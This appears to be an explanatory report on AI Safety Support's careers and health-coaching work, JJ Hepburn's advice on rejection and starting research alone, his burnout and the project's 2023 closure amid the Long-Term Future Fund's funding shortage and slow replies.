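# JJ Hepburn and AI Safety Support on burnout and wellbeing among AI safety workers

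## AI Safety Support and the wellbeing help it offered

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small Australian project that helped people get into AI safety and stay in it. AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors started the project in 2020, and Hepburn paused it indefinitely in July 2023. Most of what it did was careers help. It also backed free health coaching for anyone working in the field, and Hepburn has written in public about rejection, motivation and, in the end, burning out. Burnout is exhaustion, detachment from work and reduced effectiveness caused by lasting stress at work. (In surveys and forum posts the word is usually people's own description of themselves, with no diagnosis behind it.)

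People tend to take up this work because they think advanced AI could end very badly for everyone, so the subject of their daily work is already frightening. The career is also insecure. In 2021 Linsefors told newcomers that junior researchers generally get no job security, and that there is always a risk of researching a dead end. Much of the funding comes as short grants to individuals, many of them from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of Effective Altruism Funds. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report an acceptance rate of 37.4% in *April 2023*, the fund's payout report for the sixteen months to that April. They also concede that a grant brings none of the health insurance or office space that often comes with a job.

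These worries could compound each other. Someone who believes the stakes are enormous but can't get anyone to pay them to help may well conclude that the fault is theirs. Imposter syndrome, the persistent feeling of being less competent than others believe, is familiar enough in the field that Linsefors lists an essay about it under general research advice in *Lots of links*, a long reference page of AI safety resources.

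### The project and its money

One founder had spent most of their working time on AI Safety Support (AISS) since April 2020, and the other since June. They put up a web page in May, and in October AISS became an incorporated association in Australia. The founders wanted to fill gaps in the route into AI safety careers, so they offered practical support to early-career researchers and people moving from other fields, who could then meet the community and find out whether the work suited them. AISS said on an older page that its goal was to "empower people who want to do AI Safety research". CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile drawn from Australian charity data, also includes independent researchers among the people served and lists "helping instead of vetting" as one of the principles. That principle probably appealed to people worn down by applications, because they didn't have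 to pass a selection process to get help.

Hepburn and Linsefors couldn't do this work alongside other jobs, and most of the people they helped were students with little or no income, so they depended on donations. By November 2020, a fairly large donation they had been expecting was late, and they had no new date for it.

Bigger sums came afterwards. *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, lists $425,000 received by July 2022:

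- $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants in periodic rounds
- $200,000 from the Future Fund, a grant programme financed by the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX
- $25,000 from Effective Altruism Funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the first of these as a recommended grant from the investor Jaan Tallinn for general support, with Rethink Charity receiving the money. The $25,000 came from the LTFF and covered six months of Hepburn's salary so that he could continue giving one-to-one support. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) describe AISS as having an "unclear future" at that point. Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, thought Hepburn was doing good work and did not want him forced into a day job.

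The most important grant for wellbeing went to Hepburn himself. In the 2023 payout report, Bergal and colleagues record $80,000 to him, decided in February 2022, for health coaching of people working on AI safety. The wiki's tally leaves this grant out, probably because the fund didn't publish the report until mid-2023 and the grant is in Hepburn's name rather than the organisation's.

(A point about names, since it causes confusion. The charity AI Safety Support Ltd outlived the project. It provides fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a registered charity receives and administers money for projects that have no legal entity of their own. CivicGraph shows revenue of $5.7 million for it in data from June 2026. That figure is no guide to the size of the old support project, let alone of the coaching.)

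### Company for people working alone

Little of the programme that AISS announced in 2020 was aimed at health. But much of it put people in touch when the pandemic had stopped most in-person events, and some of it may well have eased isolation.

The simplest help on offer was a call with either founder, which anyone new to AI safety could book to talk through what to do next. Hepburn and Linsefors said they didn't have all the answers but could probably give a better overview of the careers available.

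Their longest-running event was the online AI Safety Discussion Day, which they had held since June 2020. Each one had a talk on current research, an icebreaker session and breakout discussions on whatever participants had in mind. People could present half-formed ideas for feedback or just listen. The events ran twice a month and lasted three and a half hours each. One was timed for the Americas, Europe and Africa, and the other for Asia, the Pacific, Europe and Africa, so a researcher working alone in Australia could talk to others without getting up in the middle of the night.

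Mentoring began as an experiment. Sign-up for the first round closed on 30 November 2020, and the founders planned to pair people in December and start the mentoring in January at the earliest. A third-year PhD student or an independent researcher with a few publications was qualified enough to mentor, and mentees needed no qualifications. The founders also told hesitant mentors that they were already more senior than most people in the field because it was so new, which reads like reassurance for people with imposter syndrome.

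AISS also helped grow the AI Alignment Slack, a group chat that Andrei Alexandru had created. It had channels for finding study partners, making introductions, applying to graduate school and continuing the arguments from the Discussion Days.

All of this was primarily careers and research support. No attendance figures for the Discussion Days, count of mentoring pairs, or evidence that anyone asked participants whether they felt less alone afterwards has turned up. When the project closed, one sympathetic commenter credited it with giving people outside the field's inner circles a friendly face to talk to, which is a plausible account of how the calls might have helped.

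### The Career Bottlenecks Survey

In early 2021 AISS ran a survey to find out what was holding people back. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a later study that used the answers, at first described the respondents as people AISS had already worked with. Linsefors corrected this in the comments, explaining that AISS had spread the survey as widely as it could and that most respondents were strangers. Linsefors guessed from the timing of the answers that about half of them had come through Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The sample therefore leans towards people who follow the subject online, and the results may not apply to those already employed in it.

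No total number of respondents has been found, and the published group sizes differ from question to question. The analysis has answers from 38 people in industry and 27 in academia on what information they were missing, and from 89 and 31 on what would help them. Overall, the academics were keener on reading lists, overviews and project ideas. People in industry cared more about jobs, internships, fellowships and how a line on their CV would look. They also worried more about funding, which surprised the analyst. The survey was about careers, and these results contain no measure of stress or burnout.

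Strain does show in the answers to one open question, which asked for a wish list of things that would make people more efficient. Linsefors answered the wishes one by one, first in an email to respondents and then publicly in May 2021. One person wanted to feel part of a community of like-minded people. Linsefors called this important, told them to make friends along the way, and hoped the online events would help until people could meet again. Another wanted decent pay, job security and a chance to see the results of their work. Linsefors replied bluntly that junior researchers couldn't expect security, so anyone who needed it should earn money elsewhere first, and that anyone who would be unhappy with uncertain results shouldn't do research.

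A third respondent asked for a "cure for executive function issues". Executive function is the set of mental abilities people use to plan a task, start it and stick with it. Linsefors suggested productivity coaching from a service called EA Coaching, a trial coaching scheme at the Center for Applied Rationality, and a health coach named Shay Gestal.

The published list doesn't show how common such wishes were, because Linsefors included only those that had a useful answer and gave no counts. Linsefors left AISS a few months after the survey and never analysed it in full, but recalled that a substantial share of respondents, somewhere between 20% and 70%, had asked for help that already existed and that they hadn't heard of. That range is too wide to use as a statistic. Even 20%, if right, would mean that telling people about existing services was worth doing, whether or not anyone created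 new ones.

### Free health coaching

Health coaching consists of regular non-medical sessions that help a person change habits such as sleep, exercise and handling of stress. Gestal had been giving free sessions to people in AI safety for some time before AISS funded them. The reply about executive function shows that Linsefors was sending people to her by May 2021. In December 2021 Gestal announced a partnership with AISS and said that a donation, from a donor she didn't name, had let her offer many more hours. The LTFF's $80,000 followed two months later.

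Anyone working on AI safety could book a 15-minute introductory call, followed by free, ongoing coaching. Clients brought their own health goals, and Gestal guided and taught them, found resources, and held them accountable. She listed sleep, stress, energy, focus, motivation, nutrition, exercise and ergonomics among the subjects covered.

She also said that she was not a doctor and that the sessions were not meant to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any condition. This matters little for someone sleeping badly before a deadline, but people who have depression or are too burnt out to work need proper care, which coaching of this sort could at most supplement.

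Gestal wanted to improve people's health and thereby their capacity and productivity, and the LTFF's one-line summary of its grant links the two in the same way. Healthier researchers who get more done would serve the fund's purpose of improving humanity's long-term prospects. The emphasis on productivity is slightly awkward for burnout, though, since a person who is burning out may need to do less for a good while. Nothing suggests that Gestal pushed clients to work harder. But a funder who took the stated purpose literally would want to know about output as well as health, and there is no public evidence on either.

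### Evidence that the coaching helped

The only available feedback is three testimonials from unnamed clients, which Gestal published with the December 2021 announcement and presumably chose because they were positive. One client found her intelligent and enthusiastic, left sessions with clear things to do, and felt comfortable opening up to her. Another, after two years of fatigue and joint problems and almost no progress with doctors, felt they now had a solid grasp of what was wrong. That client was also glad to hand over much of the thinking about their health and stop worrying about it. The third had been working with her for months on chronic knee pain.

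Two of the three concern physical complaints, and none mentions burnout or AI. They date from before the expansion, so they are evidence about Gestal as a coach but not about what the new money bought. The only account from the later period comes from a user who thanked Hepburn when the project closed in July 2023. This person had used the coaching, fiscal sponsorship, newsletter and Slack, and called them all "super helpful", but didn't say what the coaching had changed. A dissatisfied client would in any case be unlikely to speak up in a farewell thread.

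Even if the testimonials were honest and typical, they couldn't show how much Gestal helped. People look for a coach when things are bad, and bad patches often pass on their own, so some clients would have reported feeling better after a few months whatever she did. Isolating her effect would require at least measuring clients' sleep or stress before and after coaching, and ideally comparing them with people still on a waiting list.

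No such data have turned up. There is also no public count of clients, no record of how many sessions they had or how many dropped out, and no report on how Hepburn spent the $80,000. Bergal and colleagues give no duration for the grant, though they do for many others. Two AISS web pages survive, the links page and an older page stating its goal, but neither covers the coaching. No issue of the newsletter has surfaced. Even a count of clients would help, because $80,000 is $8,000 each for ten people but $400 each for two hundred. The only hint about demand is that Gestal said she had plenty of availability when she announced the extra hours.

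## Hepburn's advice on rejection and on starting alone

Hepburn also wrote advice for people he never met, mostly in short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people in AI safety discuss their work. The *AI safety starter pack* (2022), a guide for beginners, recommends two of them, *The Application is not the Applicant* and *Getting started independently in AI safety*. They offer careers advice and are not a substitute for mental health care, but they address being turned down and working alone, which are both hard on people.

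### The application and the applicant

Hepburn's main claim in *The Application is not the Applicant* (January 2022) is that a reviewer rejects a document, not the person who wrote it. Reviewers know only what is on the page and are unlikely to look up anything unclear. They are also short of time, because the number of applicants usually grows faster than an organisation's capacity to read applications. In the early stages, they therefore tend to look for reasons to say no. Accepting an unsuitable person is harmful, but most organisations can tolerate rejecting a suitable one (a false negative), so reviewers have to be accurate only about the people they accept.

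His evidence comes from a job he was hiring for in 2021. Everyone who didn't reach the interview stage could talk to AISS and get feedback, and he says some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. He doesn't say how many, and he judged them only from a conversation, without seeing them do the job. Still, he talked to people rejected at the first stage, which few recruiters do. He admits that some applicants look worse once interviewed, but in his experience underwhelming applications are far more common than exaggerated ones.

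He therefore tried to write "Your application was not…" in rejections instead of "You were not…". He advised rejected applicants to reread their application and see what the reviewer had turned down. He also suggested reading guides written for reviewers, because they quickly show what a tired reader will miss. One commenter pointed out that all this treats the review process as fixed and expects applicants to adapt. The criticism is fair, but applicants with a deadline close at hand can do little except adapt.

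### How much a rejection can tell you

As a made-up example, suppose 200 people apply for 10 places and 40 of them are strong. A randomly chosen applicant then has a 20% chance of being strong. If the reviewers make no mistakes and give all 10 places to strong applicants, 30 of the 190 people they reject are still strong, or about 16%. Being rejected therefore lowers the estimated chance that an applicant is strong by about four percentage points.

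With 40 places, the same perfect reviewers would accept every strong applicant, so a rejection would be conclusive evidence that an applicant was not strong. So in this example rejections are inconclusive mainly because places are scarce, and less because reviewers are hasty or afraid of a bad hire. Linsefors makes a similar distinction in *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* (2023) between competitive selection, with a more or less fixed number of places, and evaluative selection, which accepts anyone who meets a set standard. A rejection under evaluative selection is much stronger evidence about the applicant, or at least about the application.

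Several rejections also say more than one. In the 10-place example a strong applicant has a three in four chance of rejection and everyone else is certain of it, so each independent rejection multiplies the odds of being strong by three quarters. If the reviewers are poor, and only half of the places go to strong people, the odds fall much more slowly:

| Independent rejections | Chance of being strong, perfect reviewers | Chance of being strong, poor reviewers |
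|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% |

(These figures are invented too, and assume that every round has the same mix of applicants.)

Whether the rejections are independent matters a lot, because someone who sends the same vague application to ten programmes may get ten rejections for the same reason. In the extreme case, where every reviewer reacts identically, the last nine rejections add no information and the estimate stays at 16%. The applicant therefore has good reason to rewrite the application before concluding anything about themselves. Ten rejections of ten carefully revised applications would be harder to dismiss.

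None of this helps much with imposter syndrome. Someone with good reason to see a 50% chance that they are a strong applicant would drop only to about 43% after one rejection by perfect reviewers. But someone who wrongly starts at 5% stays below 5%. An honest conversation with someone who has read a lot of applications might correct that starting figure, which the arithmetic can't do.

Selection in practice appears noisy as well as competitive. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026, covers five cohorts of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These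 results probably make Hepburn's case look stronger than it is, because mentors rate only the people who were accepted. Applications could separate the strongest from the weakest of 2,200 people reasonably well and still fail to rank the few who were accepted.

Results can vary even within one programme. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a fellow reports being rejected by two other fellowships, and then by eight of the nine MATS research streams they applied to. People who got in somewhere are presumably keener to publish their results, so an account like this can't show how often persistence leads to an offer.

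### Applying more often

Hepburn thought people should apply more. In *Uncommon career advice* he wrote that applying is a skill of its own, and that people who skip an opportunity to study because they expect a rejection would usually gain more from a few hours of practice at applying than from a few more hours on their subject. He attributed most rejections to a "failure to demonstrate" the required abilities, which can happen to people who have those abilities as easily as to people who lack them. He recommended sketching applications for jobs years in advance to see what was missing.

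Hepburn also described his own habit of holding back because he thought someone else was probably better suited. He wrote that if everyone politely holds the door open, nobody walks through it. As an organiser, he had seen too few people apply, and had then talked to people who should have applied. He disliked praising himself in a CV, and found it easier to write in the third person or, better, to swap with a friend and write each other's CVs.

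More applications do seem to improve the chance of getting a place. SPAR, a programme that matches applicants with research mentors, gives figures for autumn 2025 in its *Advice for applying*. Of those who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place on at least one, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. Those who applied to more projects may simply have been better applicants. And two thirds of them still got no place after at least six applications, which is a lot of rejection to take in one round.

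Hepburn acknowledges the pain of rejection only in a parenthesis: "Rejections suck and rejection sensitive dysphoria is real." (Rejection sensitive dysphoria is a name for intense distress at being turned down.) He adds that people can practise applying without sending anything. A later post, *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, goes a little further and lets applicants put a price on the unpleasantness. An unemployed person who hates applying might value their time at £200 an hour and someone who enjoys it at £5, so the same fellowship could be worth trying for only the second person. For anyone close to burnout, weighing the unpleasantness seems a better rule than applying as often as possible.

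### Rejection letters in 2026

Hepburn's distinction is now common in the field, though there is no evidence that programmes took it from him. SPAR tells applicants that rejection "isn't a judgment on your potential to contribute to AI safety". It explains that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, look for particular skills, and decide in different ways. SPAR also acknowledges that a rejection sometimes means the applicant needs to learn more first. Hepburn says less about that case in his post, and an applicant who hears only the reassurance could waste a year.

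*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026), by CalEA, is the fullest comparison of rejection letters. CalEA, a forum user who has received many rejections, collected letters from about twenty organisations, mostly ones sent to CalEA and colleagues, and used the AI model Claude to look for common traits. Almost all of the letters invited people to reapply. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, and a few were short and generic, with hardly any guidance. CalEA doubts that the standard suggestions suit everyone. Someone who has already taken every BlueDot course, for example, may feel unable to get past the first step if they keep being told to take one.

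Some programmes do much more. ML4Good, which runs training programmes, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one for near misses and one for overqualified people who might teach instead. MARS writes again about a month later with more information and encouragement. One of CalEA's colleagues reached the third round at MATS and received long, personal feedback on their test, much of it written by a language model. Telling people they nearly got in helps more than a kind phrase, because they can use that information to correct a low opinion of themselves.

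Kind wording in a rejection can also be unhelpful. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026), a MATS fellow who had been rejected several times elsewhere found it a bit hollow to read that a programme was impressed by their profile. They thought such letters soothed applicants but hid the reason for the decision, so applicants didn't learn what to improve. They suggested that programmes write letters of recommendation for the promising people they reject, with specific strengths and weaknesses, and send the usual rejection without the compliment when they couldn't honestly write one.

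Giving full reasons for a rejection is often harder than applicants think. Linsefors, who has been on both sides, says that most applications in competitive selection fail because they didn't stand out, and that sometimes the reviewer has only a vague bad impression that another reviewer might not share. Linsefors would tell those applicants how competitive the round was and what it took to get in. If there is a fixed bar, the reviewer has to know why an applicant fell short, so Linsefors would tell them the reason.

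No programme seems to have published a follow-up comparing how rejected applicants responded to different letters, so it is unknown how much the wording matters. Rejection itself can drive people away. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying to a university club's introductory course, lost all interest in AI safety after the club rejected him, and went into ordinary machine learning engineering. It is unclear whether a better letter would have kept him.

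### Starting without permission

In July 2021, Hepburn gave advice on starting alone to people who had time and motivation but no mentor, laboratory or computing budget. He thought many of them spent too long on prerequisites such as mathematics and programming. He argued that someone with six months may as well spend them on a project. If the project fails, the field is no worse off than if they had studied more mathematics, and they will have learned how to run a project. He suggested treating that learning as the goal, so that an experiment with no useful result could still count as a success.

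The method starts with reading papers and posts with the intention of getting distracted. The reader follows whatever is interesting and, instead of summarizing, writes down questions about what is missing, what is unclear and what seems wrong. Then they look for answers. If nobody has explained a point well, clarifying it is already a small contribution. Eventually one question will be hard to stop thinking about, and that question becomes the project. Hepburn expected people to hesitate at this point because they thought nobody else would care, and told them to pursue the question anyway. They could learn techniques as the work required them.

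One commenter reasonably objected that some people don't feel held back enough and would do better to take a course in deep reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error) before attempting a project in it. This raises the question of how people can tell which group they are in. Another commenter thought beginners could turn to the course once they were out of their depth, but worried that starting so far beyond their skill could demoralise them. The first replied that beginners may not notice they are out of their depth. For example, software can alter the signals a system learns from without warning, and a novice may not know that there are tools for spotting such faults.

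Hepburn answered that advice is like medication, in that some is safe for almost everyone, some should come only from someone who knows the case, and advice meant for somebody else may do harm. When unsure, he would still aim for the harder project and fall back on the course if it proved too difficult. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because falling back depends on noticing the trouble. A beginner working alone who can't tell a software fault from a lack of talent may well blame themselves. When someone asked about reproducing published papers instead, he called it a great idea and said the best approach was whichever worked for them.

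AISS tried to provide company for people working alone. In *Enabling more feedback*, which Frances Lorenz wrote for the project in December 2021, AISS proposed online events of perhaps 90 minutes at which a researcher would briefly present their work and then discuss it freely with others. Lorenz observed that independent researchers miss the casual comments colleagues exchange over lunch, and that asking strangers for feedback can be intimidating, so AISS would ask on their behalf. One participant in the first event was "hungry for discussions" after too little contact with AI safety people, and another couldn't spare the time to attend regularly. AISS particularly wanted participants who already had concrete knowledge of the field, so the events were a poor fit for the complete beginners Hepburn had encouraged in July.

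### Urgency and fear

No interview or podcast has turned up in which Hepburn speaks directly about anxiety over AI risk. The closest he comes is in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, an August 2021 post about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. He warns against planning around the median forecast, the date by which one thinks such AI has a 50% chance of arriving, because that leaves a 50% chance of being too late.

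Hepburn's example assumes a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051, numbers he picked for ease of demonstration. He takes 2036 as the deadline. Turning an idea on a whiteboard into a working safeguard might take five years, so the idea has to exist by 2031. Projects usually overrun, so he halves the time remaining and arrives at 2026, which was about 52 months away when he wrote. (The same two deductions from the 2051 median would give roughly 2034.) He wrote that the exercise had "greatly increased my sense of urgency" and recommended that others model their timelines in similar ways.

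A commenter, Tao Lin, objected that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is much harder while models are still small, and that a good plan would therefore include testing ideas on more capable systems as they appeared. Hepburn replied that the numbers were only illustrative and that his plan did run until 2036, with 2026 as the date for the initial idea.

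This fits poorly with the advice he had given a month earlier. A beginner can hardly move freely from paper to paper, treating failed experiments as useful lessons, while believing that they have 52 months to study and then solve the problem. Hepburn noted that the schedule "could put some pressure" on time for schooling, but he didn't discuss how it might affect the person following it. One way to reconcile the two posts is to read the deadline as applying to the whole field, since no newcomer could meet it alone by giving up sleep, but a frightened reader could easily miss that.

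## Hepburn's own burnout and the closure of AI Safety Support

In 2023 AISS ran out of money while still waiting for the LTFF to decide on a grant application, and Hepburn burnt out. His advice on rejection doesn't cover this situation, because it is meant for people who get an answer. He has described what happened in replies to his closure announcement and, at more length, in the part of *Uncommon career advice* on funding. He had put off writing about it because it meant revisiting painful experiences, and he expected to write an angry rant.

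### The closure

AI Safety Support (AISS) had already been paused for a while when Hepburn officially announced the pause on 30 July 2023. He kept the post short because he thought he would never publish one if he waited until he had a longer explanation. *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* records that AISS shut down that month. Hepburn called it an indefinite pause because someone else might reopen the project one day. He wrote that a lack of funding was only part of the reason, and that he wasn't looking for offers of money.

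One reader asked Hepburn whether he had burnt out or run out of funds, and he answered, "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds." Another asked whether the LTFF had turned him down and whether he had tried a different funder. He replied that the LTFF hadn't decided, and that funding wouldn't help at this point.

Hepburn didn't expect the closure to affect the other projects that the charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, was sponsoring. The AI Alignment Slack stayed open, though he hoped someone else would take it over. He didn't say what would happen to the health coaching.

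His next project was Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. A commenter in the closure thread was already welcoming it. Ashgro handles projects' accounting, grants, expenses and staff administration, and houses them within a US public charity so that they can receive money from almost any source. It typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. In a testimonial on Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the director of the research group Timaeus praises "JJ and the team". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations include projects that Ashgro sponsors, but the sources found for this report include nothing dated 2026 about Hepburn's role there. Because Ashgro charges fees, it depends less on grants of its own, which may well suit someone who is tired of applying for them, though Hepburn hasn't given that as his reason.

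### Waiting for an answer

Hepburn lost a lot of sleep over the wait. The person making the decision was on the other side of the world, and he knew they were probably overwhelmed too. He worried about how soon he could send another follow-up email without being pushy with someone who was deciding whether he would keep his job.

Around the time of the closure, Hepburn also talked to someone who could have funded AISS for a whole year. This person hesitated, mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided. They assumed the fund had plenty of money, so they took the delay to mean that it had concerns about AISS they hadn't heard about.

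The LTFF was in fact short of money, which Hepburn learned only a few days after he announced the closure. He reasoned that AISS must have met the fund's usual standard, because the fund would otherwise have rejected it already. If he was right, the donor had mistaken near-approval for doubt. The fund has not publicly confirmed this, and it was also slow with some applications for other reasons. If Hepburn had known about the shortage earlier, he could have told the donor and perhaps found money for both AISS and the LTFF.

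By then Hepburn had given up, though he hadn't noticed it happening. He later realised that even if the grant had arrived, he would have left before AISS next needed funding, because he didn't want to apply again. The grant would have paid for some more months of work and perhaps a search for his successor.

This doesn't fit easily with his remark that information about the LTFF's finances could have been critical. He spoke to the donor only weeks before he learned of the shortage, and by then AISS was probably on pause and he may have given up. A year of funding at that stage might only have delayed the closure to 2024. An honest email several months earlier could have made more difference, but he doesn't say when he applied or how long he had been waiting.

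Hepburn thinks the uncertainty did more damage than the length of the wait. He would rather expect a decision in 90 days and get it after 85 than expect it in 30 days and get it after 35. He thinks publishing a typical response time makes things worse, because half of all applicants are still waiting when the median time has passed, and they can't tell whether the answer will come tomorrow or in several months. He compares this to a taxi app that shows the average wait worldwide but no map of where the driver is. If he applied again, he would set his own deadline and withdraw the day after it passed, so he could get on with something else.

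He also thinks funders should treat renewals differently from first grants. He knew someone who had spent a year on a grant-funded project, applied for a second year and was rejected. For the applicant, he wrote, this feels like "I got fired by someone I have never met". His earlier advice to see a rejection as a judgment of a document is much harder to follow when the document describes a year of the applicant's work.

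### Burnout or money

Another commenter in the closure thread wrote that, as far as they knew, AISS had shut down "100% because of lack of funding". They added that restarting would be difficult because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on.

Both accounts start with the money running out and imply that a late grant wouldn't have restored the project, but they give different reasons. The commenter describes people leaving because nobody was paying them. Hepburn says he would have left even after being paid, because he couldn't face another round of applications. He is the better witness on that point, since it concerns his own state of mind and the commenter claimed only to be reporting what they knew. But the commenter could still be right about the original cause, because Hepburn might not have given up if the LTFF had renewed the grant promptly.

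His account makes it plausible that uncertain funding can exhaust someone. He had no income from the project and no date to plan around, and the person he depended on wasn't answering. But he was still angry about these events when he described them, and he had been running a small organisation for three years, so strains he didn't mention may also have contributed.

It also doesn't show how often this happens. After the announcement, several people contacted Hepburn about their own experiences. Some had received grants more than once but found the process so unpleasant that they stopped applying and left their work or the field. Hepburn concedes that he had many more of these conversations because he closed AISS, and people who were happy with the fund had little reason to write to him. But unhappy applicants seldom complain in public. At least one had drafted a post but didn't feel comfortable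 publishing it.

Others have reported similar trouble with funders. Arkose, which held introductory calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, closed for lack of funding after applying to all the major funders of this kind of work. It had little money left and had received little to no feedback. This suggests that funders' silence is a wider problem, but doesn't show whether anyone at Arkose burnt out. The AI Safety Research Fund, which was raising money in 2025 to become a funder, lists "psychological harm from perpetual uncertainty" among the problems it wants to solve. It offers no data on the harm, and it had an interest in making existing funders look bad.

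### The LTFF's side

The LTFF was itself short of money. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a payout report by Bergal and colleagues, lists the fund's reserves as $992,870.53 on 3 July 2023. The fund had been spending about $1 million a month, so it had roughly a month's money left. Applications had risen from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The managers responded by putting on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were good enough to fund.

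The fund didn't tell everyone affected. In the comments on the report, one person asked whether it had notified these applicants, because they had just spoken to one who hadn't heard. Another commenter had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails, and said it had now sent an explanation. These comments support Hepburn's complaint about communication independently of his own case.

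The fullest public explanation came on 29 August, a month after AISS closed. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, the fund managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (Linch and calebp, 2023) asked for donations to the LTFF and a sister fund. They thought donations had fallen largely because FTX had collapsed, and partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had supplied about 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, was also replacing its guaranteed support with a temporary offer to match each donated dollar with two of its own. EA Funds, which ran both funds, had one full-time employee.

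By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the matching money. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half of what it wanted to spend. Although the matching offer must have helped, the speed of the response suggests Hepburn was right that openness about the shortage would have been good for the fund as well as its applicants.

Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF until that year, writes in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund hadn't done a good job of "staying fast and reliable" as it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, while the mean over the fund's whole history was 54. The two figures cover different periods, but a mean so far above the median usually indicates a minority of very long waits, and Bergal confirms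 that there were some. One commenter with experience of charity fundraising guessed that even two months would be faster than about 80% of institutional funders, so the typical applicant probably didn't do badly.

### A fund with deadlines

Hepburn's alternative was a fund with fixed rounds. Applications and donations would open together on day 1 and close together on day 90. The managers would then know how much money they had and which projects were competing for it, and would only have to rank the applicants. They would have no reason to delay a good application in the hope of more donations, or to reject one in case a better one came along later. Decisions would be due on a date that was "embarrassingly achievable".

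After each round, the fund would tell all applicants and donors how much money people had requested and how much it had granted. The shortage would be less than the gap between the two figures, since some requests would deserve rejection at any budget. Rejected applicants would learn that lack of money had played a part, and Hepburn hoped that some would then help to raise more. Under these rules AISS might still have received nothing, but it would have known by a set date, and the hesitant donor would have known that the LTFF was short of money.

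The LTFF used to run fixed rounds itself. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* describes three a year, with around 50 applications in each, before Bergal pushed for a system in which people could apply at any time. A reply to Hepburn from the fund's side explained that this system was attractive because some of the fund's most valuable grants needed very quick decisions and some applications took far longer to assess than others. With fixed rounds, easy cases would wait longer than necessary, and the fund might have to reject promising applications that it couldn't assess in time.

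If a fund took 30 days to decide after a 90-day window closed, someone who applied on the first day would wait about four months. Hepburn acknowledged this drawback and said that he had appreciated quick decisions himself. He argued that separate services should handle urgent cases and long investigations, because applicants can't know precisely what to expect when a single form covers every kind of grant.

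Separate services also need money and staff. Hepburn praised Lightspeed Grants, which announced a decision date and, in his view, kept applicants well informed when it overran. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone ran the scheme, disputed that it had overrun by more than a week or two. The scheme had distributed about $10 million in its only round, and he estimated that reviving it would require roughly $500,000 a year in running costs. He also pointed out that SFF already had a way of making very fast grants.

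Hepburn partly blamed the LTFF for the lack of alternatives to it, because he thought it crowded out new funders. He also worried about how people interpret its rejections. In his example, the fund turns down a project because a better version might come along. Somebody who could build that better version hears about the rejection, assumes that funders don't want such projects, and gives up. He once wrote that he was starting to think the fund did net harm, although he also said that it clearly did good that nobody else was trying to do. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* gives a different reason for the lack of alternatives, which is that those proposed "often die quickly" or end up doing less than planned. Both explanations could be true, since a new fund needs donors as well as applicants.

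A Fund for AI Safety hosted at Ashgro has been advertised as "coming soon", but without the names of its founders, so it is unclear whether it is Hepburn's attempt at a better design.

### Applying for money since then

The LTFF returned to grant rounds. *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round (closing on Saturday)* (calebp, 2025) announced a first deadline of 15 February 2025. There is no evidence that Hepburn's criticism prompted the change. It is also unclear how long the rounds lasted, because the fund's managers later said people could apply at any time.

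That description comes from *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), which explains why the managers were closing the fund. Many other funders had entered AI safety, the managers thought their other work was more valuable, and unusual grants had created legal difficulties. They promised to reply to everyone with a live application. With the applicants' permission, they had also passed almost all applications to Lightcone Commons, a new platform with funding rounds planned about every three months. This timetable is fairly close to what Hepburn wanted, though people can apply between rounds.

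EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on 11 August 2026 to replace the LTFF, with a full-time team. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and says that applications are always open, so the fund has kept the system that Hepburn wanted to replace. But EA Funds has made quick and reliable replies one of its top priorities, partly because people who can't get funding in time may have to take a safer job. It declined to promise a response time until it was confident of meeting it, warned that the first few months would be slower, and said that its first quarterly report, due before the end of 2026, would include an update on its figures.

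## What surveys show about strain in the field, and what help exists now

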